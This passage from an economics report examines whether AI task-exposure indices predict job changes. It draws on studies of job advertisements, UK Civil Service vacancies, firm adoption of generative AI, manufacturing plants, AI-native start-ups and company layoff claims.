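The first sum measures the effect of advertising a different mix of jobs, and the second measures the effect of changing the content of comparable jobs. The third is the additional effect when a group's share and content both change.

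Suppose employers advertise for two kinds of worker:

| | Share before | Exposure before | Share after | Exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50% | 0.6 | 40% | 0.5 |
| Technicians | 50% | 0.2 | 60% | 0.2 |

Average exposure falls from 0.40 to 0.32. The different mix accounts for −0.04 and the different content for −0.05. The remaining +0.01 arises because the new content applies to fewer analysts than before.

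In the real advertisements, average exposure fell below its 2021 level in the third quarter of 2023. Wang and colleagues calculated how much each part contributed from then on, ignoring plus and minus signs:

| Seniority | Different mix | Different content | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Junior | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Intermediate | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Senior | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |

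The intermediate group is mostly a default category. It contains every advertisement without clearly junior or senior wording, which is 87% of the sample.

These are shares of a small change, since average exposure fell by less than 4%, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards. Employers began advertising fewer of the more exposed senior jobs in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't explain the start of that shift. The content of comparable jobs hardly changed until the third quarter of 2023, which fits the spread of AI better. The change in content was similar when the researchers made comparisons only within industries, so a decline in industries sensitive to interest rates probably doesn't explain it.

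The true share due to workflow redesign could be higher or lower than 39.5%. Each group combines many employers, so its content can change because different companies are hiring, even if none of them has changed a job, and this would make the figure too high. The figure could also be too low, because when a redesign eliminates a job, the employer stops advertising it and the result is counted as a change in the mix.

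A fixed index could still have detected much of the fall in exposure, because much of it came from shifts between occupations. In a separate calculation, Wang and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the fall to observable job features, and about 90% of that part, or roughly 60% of the total, to occupation.

### The British Civil Service

Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, studied 283,484 UK Civil Service vacancies from 2018 to 2026. They had eight language models estimate how much of each task current AI could do, then averaged the estimates.

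Profession and grade explained only 4% of the variation in exposure. About 65% was between tasks within the same role, and most of the rest was between roles with the same profession and grade. Some of this variation may reflect how managers write advertisements, but standard task lists can also misstate the exposure of an employer's jobs. Economist vacancies had an average exposure score of 0.39, compared with 0.53 for O\*NET's economist task list and 0.61 for the international classification's list.

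Higher exposure predicted less recruitment later. The researchers divided jobs into 949 combinations of department, profession and grade, and measured exposure before ChatGPT's release. For a combination that usually advertised three posts a month, exposure one standard deviation higher (0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1) was associated with 10.4% fewer advertised posts in the second year after the release. The relationship was weak in the first year but was statistically significant from the second year until the data ended in March 2026.

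Ledingham and colleagues had no data on which departments used AI, so a hiring slowdown that affected exposed jobs more could have produced the same pattern. Because their scores came from the employer's own vacancies, the result is better evidence for measuring exposure within an organization than for using a national index.

The rest of the study is a simulation. The researchers asked a language model to redesign real jobs, first one role at a time and then in whole teams:

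| | Single roles | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10,000 roles | 80 teams with 1,256 posts |
| Assumed cut | None | One post per team, or 6.4% of posts |
| Main proposal | Replace 12% of tasks | Reduce 603 distinct roles to 496 |
| Effect on the work | Administration falls from 30.0% to 24.6% of working time, and checking and assurance rise from 8.7% to 14.5% | Junior posts fall by 13.6%, middle-grade posts fall by 6.7% and senior posts rise by 1.5% |

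Redesigning single roles lowered their average exposure only slightly, from 0.456 to 0.447. About two-thirds of the replacement tasks involved checking AI's output. The model often filled the freed time with routine reporting, which was more exposed than the work the person had kept.

In the team exercise, the model merged roles in 66 of the 80 teams. Some mergers were unavoidable because the removed post was the only one in its role. But in 60 teams the model could have avoided this by removing one of several identical posts, and it still merged other roles in 46 of them. Scores for separate jobs would not show how these jobs could be combined.

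The model never removed a senior post, although 54 teams had senior staff and average exposure differed little by grade. Its usual reasons were that junior and middle-grade roles had less authority to make decisions and overlapped with colleagues' work. Managers might choose differently, but none reviewed the proposals. The model also assumed that staff could take over one another's work with no loss of productivity. Some of the overlap may have come from managers reusing text in several advertisements.

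### Exposure in a few tasks and exposure across a whole job

An average exposure score is the same for a tool that does a fifth of every task and one that does all of one task in five. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) compare automatic telephone switching, which took over most of an operator's job, with software that files an academic economist's expense reports. The economist can spend the saved time on research, but the operator had little other work to do.

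*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) tested this difference with American résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023. It used the résumés of employees who developed AI to identify what each firm used AI for, then compared those uses with O\*NET's tasks. The same occupation could therefore be more exposed at one firm than at another.

Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in many ways, so the economists used differences in where firms recruited. A firm that had long hired from universities that later produced many AI graduates could adopt AI more cheaply. These were the estimated effects over five years:

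| Increase of one standard deviation | Change in the occupation's share of the firm's employment |
|---|---|
| Average exposure of its tasks | −14.5% |
| Concentration of exposure in a few tasks | +7.5% |

An index that reported how concentrated exposure is among an occupation's tasks, as well as the average, could therefore predict better. O\*NET already lists the tasks needed to calculate concentration, so researchers could add this measure without observing a redesign. But Hampole and colleagues' data largely predate generative AI, and they infer that workers moved to other tasks without observing how those workers spent their time.

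In the Civil Service, recruitment was also somewhat stronger where exposure varied more between tasks, but the difference could be due to chance. Ledingham and colleagues suggest that a company can use saved time to increase sales and hire more people, whereas a government department might use it to improve its service or cut staff.

### Junior hiring at firms that adopt generative AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied 281,000 American firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of employment.

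Junior employment at the adopting firms began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment kept growing on its earlier trend. The adopters mostly hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more, as in the ADP payroll records.

Eloundou and colleagues' scores helped identify the affected jobs. At adopting firms, junior employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7% relative to less exposed ones, compared with the same difference at other firms. Exposed tasks also became less common in junior advertisements. But senior employment kept rising in highly exposed occupations, so a single forecast for all staff in those occupations would have been wrong about senior staff.

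The Danish study found no such decline at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The two studies may measure different things, because a company can encourage employees to use a chatbot without hiring anyone to build AI into its processes. If that explains the difference, reorganization matters more than access to a tool. But firms that advertise for AI specialists might have reduced junior hiring anyway. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that interest rates caused the decline, and their results held when they compared firms in the same industry.

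The decline also began only months after ChatGPT came out, which is early for firms to have redesigned much of their work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that some firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If so, the scores may have predicted employers' beliefs about AI rather than what it had already changed about the work.

### Early losses in manufacturing

American manufacturers used AI before ChatGPT, mainly to make predictions from production data. In a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants, 22.8% reported using any AI in 2021 (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*).

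*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the early losses and later growth that the productivity J-curve describes. Plants one standard deviation higher on its index of AI use were 1.33% less productive, after adjusting for many other differences. A second method gave a loss of about 44%, but that estimate is a poor guide to the average plant because it applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having enough expertise in it.

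Plants that adopted AI had more unfinished goods in stock, bought more industrial robots and cut staff in the short term. These changes suggest that at least part of their productivity loss came from disruption to production rather than from a failure to measure new investment. About half of the loss at older plants was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well.

Employment later moved in the other direction, growing 0.8% between 2017 and 2021 at firms with AI use one standard deviation higher, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell 1.5%. A forecast of job losses could therefore look right soon after adoption and wrong four years later. The growth figure covers only surviving firms, and the surveys do not record exactly when each plant adopted AI, so they can't show when losses turn into gains.

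### Start-ups built around AI

A new company can choose its jobs from the start. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared start-ups built around AI with others from the same industry and period. The AI start-ups were 25% smaller, with a 13% higher share of engineers. Their shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15% lower, and their hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter.

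An AI start-up can have a higher share of engineers than a comparable company but fewer engineers in total. If the comparable company had 100 employees, 40 of them engineers, the start-up would have 75 employees, about 34 of them engineers. Engineering jobs would still have fallen by less than other jobs, although indices rate many engineering and software jobs as highly exposed.

Antoine Buteau's *The rise of the AI-native firm* reports that 990 of the 2,891 start-ups from the investment program Y Combinator had labeled themselves as AI companies. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* gives an average of 13 employees at these companies and 42 at the others. Most of that gap disappears when companies are compared within the same industry and period. In a broader sample of companies with venture capital, AI start-ups were only 12% smaller.

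Kim and Koning separate AI that helps employees work from AI that a company builds into its product. According to HRD, start-ups that named more AI coding tools in their job advertisements were not smaller after the researchers adjusted for other differences, but those with AI in their product employed about ten fewer people than comparable companies. FazeShift, a company that founders studied in the experiment on reorganizing start-ups, has a team of ten and makes software that sends invoices and collects payments.

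Clerks at FazeShift's customers used to do some of the work that it automates. An index could correctly rate those clerks as exposed, but FazeShift's staff records would not show what happened to them. The start-up may look unusually productive while any job losses occur at other companies.

Smaller companies don't necessarily mean fewer jobs overall. If every start-up were 25% smaller, a third more start-ups would keep total employment the same. A researcher interviewed in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026) expects AI to create more firms rather than more jobs, and a coauthor reports that investors are backing more companies with smaller sums. The comparison is also only a correlation, since founders who can raise money easily for an AI product may not need to hire a large sales team first.

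### What companies say about AI and staffing

Company announcements are weaker evidence because they rarely include a comparison group. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna said that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again.

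Klarna's prospectus shows that its own workforce fell 38%, from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024. This doesn't confirm the claim about 700 agents, because much of Klarna's customer service came from outsourcing companies, whose employees are not in those figures. Klarna had also largely stopped hiring, so its workforce shrank as people left.

The software company Salesforce also made its main cut in customer support. HRD reports that the company cut 4,000 support jobs and that chief executive Marc Benioff said it needed "less heads with AI." A task-exposure index would have flagged these workers. The payments company Block announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Chief executive Jack Dorsey attributed the cut to "intelligence tools." A company-wide total like Block's can't show whether exposed occupations lost more jobs than others.

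Counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI are also weak evidence. As the French Treasury noted, some companies blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons, and investors may prefer that explanation to weak sales. These counts also miss jobs that employers never filled, which were the main source of the decline in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data.

Lists of AI-related job cuts can mix several causes. HRD's list includes about 600 jobs in Meta's AI division and nearly 48,000 at the delivery company UPS, where the cuts were part of a broader restructuring.

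### How many firms have redesigned their workflows

Surveys suggest that most companies had done little to redesign their workflows by the mid-2020s. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, 21% of respondents whose organizations used generative AI said they had fundamentally redesigned at least some workflows. In McKinsey's next survey, cited by Wang and colleagues, 23% of respondents said their organizations were expanding their use of AI agents in at least one business function, and another 39% said their organizations were experimenting with them.

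Few of these efforts have clearly raised profits. In the same 2025 survey, 39% of respondents reported any effect of AI on their organization's operating profit. The survey answers are managers' own judgments, and two managers may disagree about what counts as a fundamental redesign. If the figures are roughly right, most employment studies so far have tested exposure scores mainly at companies that kept their old workflows.

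### Whether the affected workers are the ones the indices flag

The indices seem better at identifying affected occupations than affected workers. Customer support staff and junior workers in exposed occupations have lost opportunities, as exposure-based forecasts would suggest, but senior people in the same occupations have often kept their jobs or gained.

Hampole and colleagues estimate that exposure accounts for about 14% of the variation in how occupations' shares of employment changed. This is the closest any study here comes to counting correct and incorrect predictions across all occupations. The researchers knew which AI applications each firm had developed, so an index based only on what AI could do would probably explain less.

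AI affected some workers through their employers rather than their tasks. Hampole and colleagues estimate that food preparation workers lost employment share, even though AI could do little of their work, because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

AI's effect on managers is harder to predict from an exposure index. Lee (2026) argues in *Position* that workflow changes, such as firms redesigning teams around new bottlenecks, are difficult to infer from broad exposure scores. A start-up with 25% fewer employees has fewer people to supervise, so it may need fewer managers even if AI can't do any of a manager's tasks.
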